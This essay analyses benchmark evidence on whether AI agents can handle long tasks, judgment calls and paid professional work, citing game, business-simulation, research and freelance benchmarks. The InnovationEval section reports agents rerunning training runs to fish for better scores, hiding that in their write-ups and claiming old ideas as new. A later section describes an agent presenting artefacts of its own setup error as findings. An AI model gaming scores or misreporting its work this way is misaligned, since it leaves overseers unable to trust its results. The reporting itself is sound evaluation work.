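The drop from 98% to 17% is informative because the screen, the controls and most of the rules stay the same, and the hardest setting mainly makes weak choices more harmful. In *『Slay the Spire』最高難易度を最新AIモデルにプレイさせると“後半でやたら苦戦する”との研究*, an article for the Japanese games magazine AUTOMATON, Fujiwara (2026) describes a study which found that the newest models struggled late in the game and died because they played too safely. This is probably because dangerous optional fights bring better rewards, so a player who avoids them stays healthy for a while but meets the last opponents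 with a weak deck. The caution seems to work for most of the run, and by the time it fails the player can no longer correct it.

Prior knowledge explains some of the models' success, since people have written a great deal about the original game. Epoch AI therefore used the sequel, which came out in 2026, as a check. GPT-6 Astra won more often in the sequel, but the sequel's hardest setting is easier, so the higher win rate doesn't mean that it understood the new game better. Top human players' results allow a rough adjustment for difficulty. Their odds of winning (wins per loss) are about 3.4 times as high in the sequel as in the original, while GPT-6 Astra's are about 2.6 times as high. If GPT-6 Astra had depended heavily on what it had read about the original, its odds should have risen much less than the human players' odds, or even fallen.

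With enough practice, a program can learn to make choices whose consequences appear much later. *Amber Eye*, by a programmer who publishes as 8e9f, describes a program that contains no language model and began with almost no knowledge of the game. It learned from the results of about 13.8 million games, which it played on a desktop computer over roughly a month. It then won 90 of 100 runs at the top difficulty with one of the game's characters. The program faced the same long gap between choices and consequences as Epoch AI's agents, but the two results are not directly comparable. Unlike those agents, it does not have to read the screen, and it can examine 262,000 possible positions before each move.

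That gap covered many moves but little time. A simulator can play hundreds of moves in a fraction of a second, so the program could learn from a bad card choice almost immediately. An employer has to wait months to discover a bad hire. Feedback that comes many steps later is therefore a much smaller obstacle to training when developers can run those steps quickly and repeatedly.

According to Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to get substantially better over ten plays of a board game. This weakens the claim that agents cannot learn from experience, at least where each attempt ends with a clear result. An agent has much less to learn from in a year with one client than in ten complete games.

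### Simulated businesses

A business simulation adds money, customers and rules that the agent has to discover. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine. The best models made good profits in some runs, but every model also had runs in which it failed, for example because it misread a delivery date and never recovered. These failures did not cluster around the time when the model's context window filled up, so running out of context was probably not the main cause.

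The OPPO AI Agent Team's *EcoGym* (2026) rebuilt the vending business as open software and added two other businesses. In Vending, the agent finds products, orders stock and sets prices, while demand follows seasonal patterns hidden from the agent. In Freelance, it chooses and completes paid jobs, and each failure raises its stress toward a hidden burnout threshold. In Operation, it runs a content platform whose users gradually leave unless it intervenes. It can raise engagement, but this lowers content quality, which affects whether users stay.

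Each simulation can last 365 days. With the daily limits on actions, that allows up to 1,460 actions in Vending, 1,825 in Freelance and 365 in Operation. The agent sees the immediate effect of an action but has to infer the rules behind it. These are some of the average results:

| Model | Vending: net worth | Freelance: income | Operation: daily users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 11,272 | 2,697 | 1,396 |
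| Gemini 3 Flash | 5,676 | 1,816 | 1,194 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 2,125 | 286 | 1,210 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1,844 | 242 | 1,595 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,062 | 1,434 | 1,096 |

No model led in all three businesses. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attracted the most users in Operation but earned the least in Freelance. Across the nine models with published scores, the rank correlation is 0.4 between Vending and Operation, 0.2 between Vending and Freelance, and −0.3 between Freelance and Operation. A correlation of 1 would mean that the models rank in the same order in both businesses, and −1 that the order is reversed. The correlations would probably be higher if one general skill at interactive decisions explained most of the results.

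These figures give little support to the first view's assumption of a general ability to act, but nine models are too few to rule it out. Results also varied a lot between runs, with Claude Sonnet 4.5's Freelance income averaging 242 with a spread of 374. By late 2026, companies had also released much stronger models.

Limited memory also makes the results harder to interpret. The agents in *EcoGym* could see only their latest 128 steps. An agent that used all four of its daily actions in Vending could therefore see only the last 32 days, which makes a seasonal pattern very hard to notice. A poor result could reflect bad judgment or the lack of records that any shopkeeper would have.

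### Research with an expensive score

Feedback in machine-learning research comes more slowly than in a game but faster than after a hiring decision. A program can score a new training method, but each score takes hours of computing and varies by chance. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report on InnovationEval, a test in which an agent must invent such a method. They compared the agents' methods with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a technique from a recent human-written paper. This technique has a model teach itself from its previous mistakes.

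GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the paper, each received 3,000 GPU hours and no internet access. They had to come up with ideas, implement them, run experiments, analyse the results and decide what to try next. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch AI compared scores after similar training time. Most of that gain seemed to come from earlier methods it had copied. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

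Both agents exaggerated what they had done. When their ideas failed, they repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If an unchanged method's scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. The agents' records show that both understood this effect. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", yet mentioned them only in passing in its final write-up, and GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out entirely. Both also presented old or ineffective ideas as new discoveries in their write-ups.

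A shortage of good ideas was only part of the problem. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training and remembered its details. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the paper's method, without mentioning where it came from. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original. Deciding whether to persist after a failed experiment takes judgment. Researchers will keep looking for the fault in the code if they know the idea works, but may reasonably stop if they doubt it.

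The comparison is harsh on the agents because Epoch AI chose a method that had succeeded, whereas most human attempts to improve training probably fail and never become papers. A fairer test would give experienced researchers the same starting code, computing budget and deadline, and count how often they produced something as good. The result also covers only one invention. But the misleading write-ups are a problem whatever the human success rate, because someone has to check every result before using any of them.

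### When only people can judge

Agents sometimes have no score to measure their progress. When METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, the model generally did better than an early version of its predecessor, and it solved some tasks that every public model METR had tested had failed. On a more open-ended research task, however, it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. This was only one task, but it shows that the model's programming skill did not guarantee that it would work on the right problem.

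METR then built more tests of this kind. Its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) used a benchmark of conceptual argument and a task called Sunlight, in which an agent carries out open-ended research and writes a report. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues included judgment tasks in its tests of how well AI could automate AI research.

In one of these tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, which METR researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Accounts of this result differ, so it is safer to conclude only that the designs were mostly poor. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

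Designing an evaluation is an example of a judgment task. A plausible design may be too easy, let agents cheat, or measure the wrong skill, and nobody can be sure until someone has built it and run it on several models. METR's researchers therefore had to predict how useful each design would be. They have seen many evaluations succeed and fail, but their predictions could still be wrong.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) reduces judgment to picking the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the margin of error around the model's score is about ten percentage points either way, so even the best model may have done little better than guessing.

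The gap between the model and the experts is probably larger than it looks in the raw scores, because the experts sometimes disagree with each other. If each label comes from one expert, a second expert agrees with it 77% of the time, and the two make mistakes independently, then each expert would be right about 87% of the time. A model that agreed with those labels 60% of the time would be right about 64% of the time, so the gap in accuracy would be 23 points instead of the 17 in the raw scores.

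Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026, and they did no better. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports that two scored near chance and one scored below it. Guessing could easily produce scores between about 40% and 60% on a test of this size, so the rerun is weak evidence that judgment got worse. It is better evidence that judgment had not improved as much as programming ability, since these models were much stronger at programming than those of a year before.

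*TASTE* is also useful for the dispute over long tasks because each choice takes one step, so errors can't build up. Agents that could work on software for months might still fail at *TASTE*, as the second view predicts.

### Why scored practice may explain the gap

Newsroom America attributes the difference to reinforcement learning, which has driven the gains in programming and mathematics but is harder to use without a quick, clear score. Sayash Kapoor, a main proponent of the third view, told the press that METR's results on open-ended tasks did not surprise him, though he thought much more work was needed to understand them.

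Slow feedback is such a handicap because small improvements take many results to detect. Suppose a habit raises an agent's chance of success from 50% to 52%. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level would require about 9,800 attempts with the habit and 9,800 without it. 8e9f's program played that many games in about an hour. The advertising agency with 1,000 client accounts, each of which gives one clear result a year, would need almost 20 years. Within a year, it could detect a habit that raised renewals from 50% to 60%, but most good habits in an office probably make much smaller differences.

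Instead of waiting for the final result, developers can pay experts to rate each decision or train another model to predict the experts' ratings. The agent then gets feedback within minutes, but it learns what pleases the raters, which may differ from what works. The reruns in InnovationEval show that this can go wrong even with an objective score, because the agents found a way to raise the score without improving the method. More practice against such a score could teach them to do this more skilfully.

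If scored practice is the cause, progress should have sped up most where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for acceleration in four measures: its general index of AI capabilities, METR's horizons, a set of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Progress accelerated on the first three. Models that reason in words before answering made a one-off jump, then improved about two to three times as fast as models that don't reason this way. Epoch AI noted that these three measures are concentrated in programming and mathematics, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

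WeirdML complicates this explanation because its problems are easy to score, yet Epoch AI found no acceleration on them. Agents get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a set-up that AI companies have not focused on in training. The data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so Epoch AI could have missed a change. But if the result holds, automatic scoring is not enough to speed up progress. Companies also have to train their models on similar tasks, and what the models learn from other programming tasks may only partly carry over.

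Checks also help an agent while it works, however it was trained. Suppose an agent has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. If it can reliably test each attempt, it will find a correct solution within ten attempts about 97% of the time. Without the test, it has to submit one attempt unchecked and succeeds 30% of the time. Part of the gap between programming and judgment tasks may therefore come from the chance to retry rather than from how well agents choose.

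Researchers could directly measure how much programming agents depend on feedback by hiding the tests until the agents submit their work. If the agents' success rate falls to roughly the level seen in judgment tasks, training has mostly taught them to use feedback. If it stays high, training has given them some ability to recognise good work without feedback, which would be more useful in an office.

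### Context, perception and difficulty

The most plausible alternative explanation for some of these failures is that the agents lacked context. To design a useful evaluation for METR, an agent would need to know which tests METR already has, what went wrong with earlier ones and what its staff want to learn next. Without that knowledge, an excellent researcher from another field might also produce designs that METR didn't want.

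However, more background does not seem to solve the problem. When Epoch AI gave models about as much context as a new employee would have, the models still did worse on open-ended work, such as designing informative experiments, than on well-defined work. *TASTE* and the philosophical arguments also depend less on private information about an organisation. The human experts' extra knowledge comes mostly from years of seeing which proposals and arguments held up. That experience could count as context, but it is also a slow form of scored practice, so the two explanations partly overlap.

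Poor perception explains some game results better than it explains poor judgment in general. Gemini's success at Pokémon with better screen-reading software suggests that some apparently bad decisions are mistakes about what is on the screen. In Slay the Spire, though, GPT-6 Astra read the same kind of screen well enough to win 98% of runs at the base difficulty. Small misreadings could still matter more at the hardest setting, where fewer mistakes are enough to lose a run. Poor perception can hardly explain bad choices in text-only tasks such as *TASTE*.

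Judgment tasks may also be harder, since even human experts reach only an estimated 77% on *TASTE*. But difficulty alone cannot explain why people do better than models there and worse than models on many programming problems. Compared with people, models seem to do better mostly on the kinds of tasks where they have had quick, reliable feedback.

Whether skill transfers from checkable tasks to judgment tasks matters for the first view. Its supporters can point out that mathematics once seemed to need deep insight, and that models became good at it by practicing on problems with known answers. A model that learns to question its own proofs might also learn to question a business plan. The evidence so far suggests that transfer is weak. Claude Mythos 5 improved at hard software tasks but still chose poor measures of success, and the models in the *TASTE* rerun had become far better at programming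 but no better at picking proposals. Neither case rules out gradual transfer, since the tests are small and models might need to pass some threshold before it shows.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Some choices that people had to make by judgment can now be checked against results. An online shop, for example, may have tested two versions of a page on thousands of customers and recorded which one sold more. Before the test, its staff could only argue about which was better. A research funder may know which of its older projects led to useful results. Agents could practice judgment on records like these and be scored without waiting years for the outcome.

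An experiment could start with several copies of one open-weight model and have each choose between the same pairs of options. One copy would get only the two options. Another would get much more background, including the customers' history and the organisation's earlier decisions. A third would get a written description in place of screenshots. A fourth would first practise on thousands of past choices, with reinforcement learning rewarding it for picking the option that later did better. All of them would then face new choices from organisations that were not in the practice data. Each explanation predicts a different pattern:

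| Main cause of poor choices | Effect of more background | Effect of text in place of screenshots | Effect of scored practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | Large gain | Little change | Little change in new organisations |
| Poor perception | Little change | Large gain | Some gain, mostly with screenshots |
| Too little scored practice | Little change | Little change | Large gain, even in new organisations |

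The test choices would have to postdate the model's training data or come from private archives, so that the model doesn't already know the outcomes. Researchers would also need a copy of the model that had practised for equally long on programming problems. If that copy improved as much at choosing between shop pages, skill would be transferring from checkable work, and developers would have less need of special records. People with no experience of the organisations should also take the test. Otherwise, a low score might only mean that nobody could have predicted the results.

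A further round could test whether practice on shop pages also helps the model choose between research proposals. If it does, good judgment would be fairly general, and companies could train it wherever suitable records exist. If it helps only with shop pages, companies would need records for every kind of decision. Many organisations lack these because they usually see the outcome of only the option they chose.

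## Do agents finish paid work to a professional standard?

Tests of paid work score the finished product, because clients pay for work they can use and seldom see the decisions behind it. To do well, an agent has to carry out many steps, judge its own output and decide when it is good enough to hand over. In November 2026, the best agent completed about 40% of a set of real freelance projects to a professional standard, up from 2.5% for the best agent a year earlier. That month, no model met the standard that one research organisation sets for its own staff.

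### Real freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly for clients on online freelance platforms. The projects include video production, architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60. A few very large projects pull up these averages, and the medians were 11.5 hours and $200.

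An agent receives the written brief and the input files, such as photographs or floor plans, and returns finished work. Three people compare it with the professional's work and decide by majority whether it satisfies the brief at least as well and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. The judges don't use a detailed checklist because in early trials some designs met every item on one and still looked unprofessional.

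Judging a project took 11.4 minutes on average, and the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. Because almost every project failed, they would have agreed often even by chance. Two judges who each accepted 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex. The expected drop matters more now that many projects pass, since a judge can spot a missing video within minutes but might overlook a wrong measurement in a building plan.

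The index tests how well agents carry out long projects more than how well they talk with a client. Mazeika and colleagues asked the freelancers for missing details and materials so that each project could stand alone, although Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* describes the briefs as underspecified. The researchers left out work that requires talking with the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. An agent could therefore complete every project in the index and still be bad at finding out what a client wants.

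### From 2.5% to 41.3%

In October 2025, the best agent was Manus, a commercial product that completed 2.5% of the projects, or six of the 240. Those six were worth $1,720 in total, 1.2% of the value of all the projects. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' comments from about 400 evaluations into four kinds of failure, which could overlap:

| Kind of failure | Share of agents' work affected | Example |
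|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of simple shapes |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% | An eight-second video instead of eight minutes |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% | An empty file |
| Inconsistencies | 14.8% | A house that looks different from each angle |

An agent could have caught many of these failures by opening the file and looking at it. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures to agents' inability to check their work and fix mistakes, especially when checking requires walking through a building model or playing a game. Agents did better at sound effects, logos, reports and interactive charts.

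The scores barely rose for months. Dunham (2026), in *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had the top score for June, at 4.17%. Udari Madhushani Sehwag, who worked on the index, told Dunham that agents could complete parts of a project but could not reliably complete all of it. For example, a window design might look beautiful, but no client would pay for it if the dimensions were wrong.

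Five months later, Anthropic (November 2026) reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

Better software around the models probably explains only a small part of this rise. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the first agents had only an hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. The index's developers then installed more programs and gave the agents much more time. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only 4% with these improvements, so most of the gain since then must have come from better models or further changes.

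The rise may also look more sudden than the underlying improvement because a client rejects a project if any important part is wrong. Suppose a project has ten requirements and an agent has the same independent chance of meeting each. If that chance rises from 73% to 91.5%, the chance of meeting all ten rises from 4% to 41%. Mazeika and colleagues had already seen steady improvement when they asked judges which of two agents came closer to completing a project, even though both usually failed. This pattern fits the first view's argument about small gains in accuracy.

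### Shorter assignments

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) takes tasks from a much wider range of office jobs. Professionals wrote 30 tasks for each of 44 occupations, or 1,320 in total, and OpenAI published 220 of them. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a quote from a client's request and a price list. In another, a supervisor at a detective agency combines two investigators' reports into one. The tasks take people about seven hours on average, come with all the necessary instructions, and usually end in a document or spreadsheet. Experts compare the model's work with a professional's and are not limited to a checklist.

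When GDPval came out, the experts preferred the best model's work, or had no preference, in just under half of cases. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74%, with 60% wins and 14% ties. Mercor's *The GDPval leaderboard*, which covers only the 220 public tasks, now lists a top score of 79.9%. Mercor ran the test separately from OpenAI, so better models may not explain all of the difference from 74%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* leaves out GDPval and reports scores on newer tests of professional work instead.

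Some of the progress on GDPval may come from tasks becoming easier over time. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks assume a date that has since passed. One, for example, calls for an outlook on the energy market in the first half of 2025, and a model with web access can now look up what happened.

High scores on GDPval also don't mean that models can do every text-based task at a professional level. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on tasks from 11 demanding fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading. GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 16.4%. Safety filters lowered both scores by blocking some cybersecurity and biology tasks, and Kan and colleagues deliberately chose difficult work. Still, Claude Fable 5.2 did much worse on these tasks than on the freelance projects, even though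 few of the GDPx tasks require video or 3D modelling.

### Interaction, length or media

Brand and Burnham compared the index and GDPval with APEX-Agents, Mercor's test of work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The scores are from February 2026.

| | APEX-Agents | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person | 2 hours | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual output | Text | Documents and spreadsheets | Video, images, sound and 3D models |
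| Materials | Many irrelevant files | Only what the task needs | Only what the task needs |
| Conversation with a client | None | None | None |
| Best score | 30% | 74% | 4% |

None of these tests includes conversation with a client, so it cannot explain the differences between the scores. Adding it could make the work harder, because the agent would have to find out what the client wants but hasn't said. It could also help, because the client could point out mistakes in a draft before the agent built on them.

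Task length doesn't fully explain the scores either, since they were lower on two-hour tasks than on seven-hour ones, possibly because Mercor deliberately made the two-hour tasks hard for models and surrounded them with irrelevant files. But length probably accounted for much of the Remote Labor Index's low scores in 2025. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of two hours and 17 minutes. Assuming a constant risk of failure throughout a project, it would have had a 3% chance of completing one of median length.

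By late 2026, project length explained much less of the failure. With a 50% horizon of 40 hours and a constant risk of failure per hour, GPT-6 Astra would have at least an 82% chance of completing each project in the shorter half of the index, and so would complete at least 41% of all projects even if it failed every longer one. It scored about 21%. Under the same formula, that score implies a horizon of at most about nine hours for this kind of work.

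Multimedia work probably accounts for much of the remaining gap. Brand and Burnham concluded from the ten public projects that such work takes so long because it involves many fiddly details. A 3D model and five short animations of a set of earbuds took 60 hours, and a musical arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" took 30. Such projects require an agent to look or listen, notice that something is slightly off and adjust it, perhaps hundreds of times. The agents also had poor tools for this. Photoshop did not run on the system some of them used, so they had to use less capable free programs.

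Perception has since improved quickly. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 0.84 out of 1 on a test of reading printed sheet music for string quartets, compared with 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better perception could have raised scores on the freelance projects considerably without making agents any better at handling clients.

Nobody has published a comparison that separates the effect of a project's length from the effect of the media it involves. The index's developers could make one from their existing results by grouping projects by both duration and type of output. If agents completed 30-hour writing projects much more often than 30-hour video projects, media would be the main obstacle. To measure the effect of interaction, the developers could remove a few requirements from each brief and let the agent ask a person about them. An agent that asked good questions should score almost as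 well as it did with the full brief.

### Epoch AI's own office work

Epoch AI tested agents more directly, on work that its own employees do. In *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026), the researcher Anson Ho chose three tasks and spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an agent to do each. He counted a task as done only if he would use the result in practice, and all three attempts failed.

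For the first task, Claude Code had to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. It produced a working site, but the site lacked some features and many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's. Ho gave AI a 10% chance of doing this to his standard by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by late 2027.

The second task was to write an article from survey results that Ho supplied. Claude Opus 4.5 left out the graphs and some of the survey questions. Ho then made about 40 comments over two rounds, as colleagues would on a draft. Claude fixed some of the problems but introduced others, and Ho decided it would be easier to start again. He thought AI had a 5% chance of succeeding by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance by around the end of 2028.

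The third task, copying a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch AI's website and the newsletter service Substack, takes Ho about two hours and requires hardly any judgment. Claude's browser extension had trouble copying the text. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser agent, copied the main text but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the unfinished article to more than 10,000 subscribers. Ho expected this task to become automatable by about mid-2028, slightly before the task of writing an article.

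These failures have different causes. Copying an article is mainly a problem of operating software, and computer use has improved a lot since February. Writing the article is closer to the problem the second view emphasises, because Claude still had no reliable sense of what Ho wanted after 40 pieces of feedback. But Ho thought that poor data analysis and graphs held Claude back as much as the writing did, so this failure can't be attributed to judgment or learning alone.

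By October, Epoch AI had expanded the exercise to 11 tasks and six models. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored the results against the requirements an employee's work would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues would have rejected every piece of work or asked for revisions if a person had submitted it.

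A score of 65% may overstate how much work the agents saved, because they may have met mostly the easier requirements and somebody still has to find and fix the mistakes. In one task, Claude Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a human designer made a simple one that readers could understand at once.

The score also excludes a basic chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues removed because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Epoch AI now partly automates this work. If every task counted equally and the model had scored 100% on this one, its average would have been about 68%. More importantly, a test that drops tasks once agents master them understates how useful agents are.

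### A bad decision midway through a task

One of the October failures shows how a small decision can spoil later ones. In a pilot experiment on other AI models, GPT-6 Astra set each model's token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do.

Such an error can reverse a comparison. Suppose model A reasons briefly and gets 60% of questions right, while model B reasons at length and gets 80% right when it finishes. If the limit cuts off 40% of model B's runs at random and the experimenter counts those runs as wrong, model B's score falls to 48%. The experimenter would wrongly conclude that model A was better, and might not choose model B for the next experiment.

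Setting the limit too low was a minor mistake. Human researchers make similar ones, and they run pilot experiments partly to catch them. Misinterpreting the missing answers was more serious. GPT-6 Astra could have rerun a few of the failed attempts with a higher limit. If answers had appeared, that would have confirmed that the limit was the cause, and GPT-6 Astra could have corrected the whole experiment with little extra work.

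Like the agents in the wholesale simulation, GPT-6 Astra was reading evidence that its own earlier choice had distorted. In both cases, the environment provided useful feedback, but the agent could use it only if it checked what else might have caused the result. A longer time horizon would not help much if the agent spent the extra time analysing misleading data.

Newer models still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for employees. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's general capabilities index, and none met it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates this result to 17 November, eight days after Anthropic published Claude Fable 5.2's score of 41.3% on the freelance projects.

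The two results are compatible. A freelance client supplies a complete brief and judges one product, while much of Epoch AI's work requires an employee to decide what is worth finding out and how to present it. An agent can also pass the freelance test by completing some projects, whereas Epoch AI asks whether it can hand over a recurring task to an agent. However, Epoch AI's results cover only 11 tasks at one research organisation, so they provide little evidence about accounting, sales or customer service.

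### Tasks that agents finish inside AI companies

AI companies have much larger records of real work, because their researchers delegate tasks to agents all day. For *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent had succeeded. From January to July, success rates generally rose across tasks of different lengths. But more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours required at least one human intervention.

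OpenAI also announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is consistent with the figures on interventions, because an intern that needs several corrections to finish a three-day task is still useful, though finishing it alone would be a greater achievement. OpenAI found that agents were especially good at troubleshooting its research infrastructure. One team stopped holding office hours for researchers with technical problems. High-level planning still accounted for only a tiny share of the agents' output.

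OpenAI published newer figures in its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents completed 46% of delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Results varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the process of running a trained model. Agents therefore usually fail at some kinds of programming, even though it is their strongest field.

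Naam, a technology writer, compared data from OpenAI and Google with extrapolations from METR's chart, which estimate a model's horizon on METR's tasks from its score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as that inside Google.

Naam also estimated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models available on 1 September. This was 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons would be about 12 and nine minutes. If his smaller ratios use the same internal figures, the matched estimates were a little over six hours for both companies. The larger ratios are therefore partly due to comparing against better models than the companies' employees were using.

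OpenAI's figures suggest that the size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. Agents that complete 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours have a 50% horizon of perhaps two or three hours. METR's horizon of about a working week is 13 to 20 times as long, which is still a large gap but much smaller than Naam's 133. The ratio is smaller because the agents' success rate at OpenAI falls only gradually as tasks get longer. Their 50% horizon of two to three hours is ten to 15 times their 80% horizon of 12 minutes, whereas a constant risk of failure per minute would make it only about three times as long.

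A mixture of easy and hard work could explain this gradual decline, as it could for GPT-5's results on METR's tasks. Agents may do well at long checks on training runs and badly at short pieces of difficult code. Some requests may also be impossible, which is one of the objections discussed in Naam's essay. If 15% of requests were impossible regardless of length, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a constant risk of failure over time on those other tasks, its 80% horizon would be just over a quarter as long as if every request were possible. If 20% were impossible, it could not reach 80% even on the shortest tasks.

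METR's tasks contain few such traps, since METR wants to compare agents with people who can do the work. METR has also warned for some time that its scores don't translate directly into useful output. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), agents tried to solve 18 real problems from two large software projects, which took the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. The agents' code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the code that METR reviewed was ready to merge. An agent with a long horizon on tasks scored by tests can therefore have a much shorter one when a colleague has to accept the result.

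METR's own research shows gaps as large as Naam's. Ho cites METR's finding that horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen are 40 to 100 times shorter than the main figures. Newsroom America cites MIT Technology Review's observation that people often misread the original chart because its measures are complex. Naam's comparison is therefore strong evidence against reading METR's horizons as the length of job an employer can hand over, but weaker evidence that METR measured its own tasks badly.

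Naam also claims that the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. If this continues, it will undermine forecasts that use METR's doubling time to predict when agents will take over ordinary research work. But the September report describes a shift in what OpenAI's employees delegate, towards longer and higher-level work, and people naturally give harder assignments to an assistant that has handled easier ones well. Success rates could then rise slowly even if the agents were improving fast. METR avoids this problem by giving different models the same tasks.

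OpenAI could settle much of this by giving a fixed sample of January requests to each new model and having researchers judge whether they would use the results. A similar sample from Anthropic would be especially useful. Naam could make little use of Anthropic's data because the company has not published comparable figures, and a METR study suggesting that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there was heavily redacted.

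## When does a capable agent replace a worker?

An employer who gives a task to an agent still has to pay someone to check the result, and to redo the task if the agent failed. The number of workers the employer needs depends on how long this checking and redoing takes, how much of the job the agent can do, and how much more customers buy once the product gets cheaper. Simple formulas show why the same agent could cut employment in one occupation and raise it in another.

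### One task

Suppose a task takes a person H hours. An agent completes it with probability p, and the person spends v hours reviewing the result. If the result is bad, the person throws it away and does the whole task. The expected human time is:

v + (1 − p)H

Suppose a task takes a person ten hours to do and two hours to review. The best agent on the freelance projects of the Remote Labor Index succeeded 41% of the time, and that rate would leave 7.9 hours of human work. A rate of 85% would leave 3.5 hours. Delegating saves time when this total is below H, so p must exceed v/H, which is 20% here. An agent that fails most of the time can therefore still be worth using if checking its work is much quicker than doing it.

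| Agent's success rate | Human hours with a two-hour review | With a 30-minute review | With a six-minute review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41% | 7.9 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 85% | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| 99% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

At a 41% success rate, people spend most of their time redoing failed work, so a better agent would help them most. At 99%, they spend nearly all of it on review, and even a perfect agent would leave two hours of work per task. The employer would then need one person for every five employed before. To need almost nobody, the employer must also cut review time. A higher success rate doesn't do this by itself, because the reviewer can't tell in advance which results are bad and has to look at all of them. Review time falls when a program can check the results, or when the agent's record is good enough for the employer to check only a sample.

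The formula overstates the human time if the person can send failed work back to the agent. If each new attempt has the same chance of success, the expected review time is v/p, which is 4.9 hours at 41% and 2.4 hours at 85%. But some agents fail at the same tasks every time, as GPT-5 did on many of METR's tasks, and then retrying only adds review time. The formula also leaves out the time it takes to explain the task. An hour of explanation would raise the break-even success rate in the example from 20% to 30%.

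### Skipping the review

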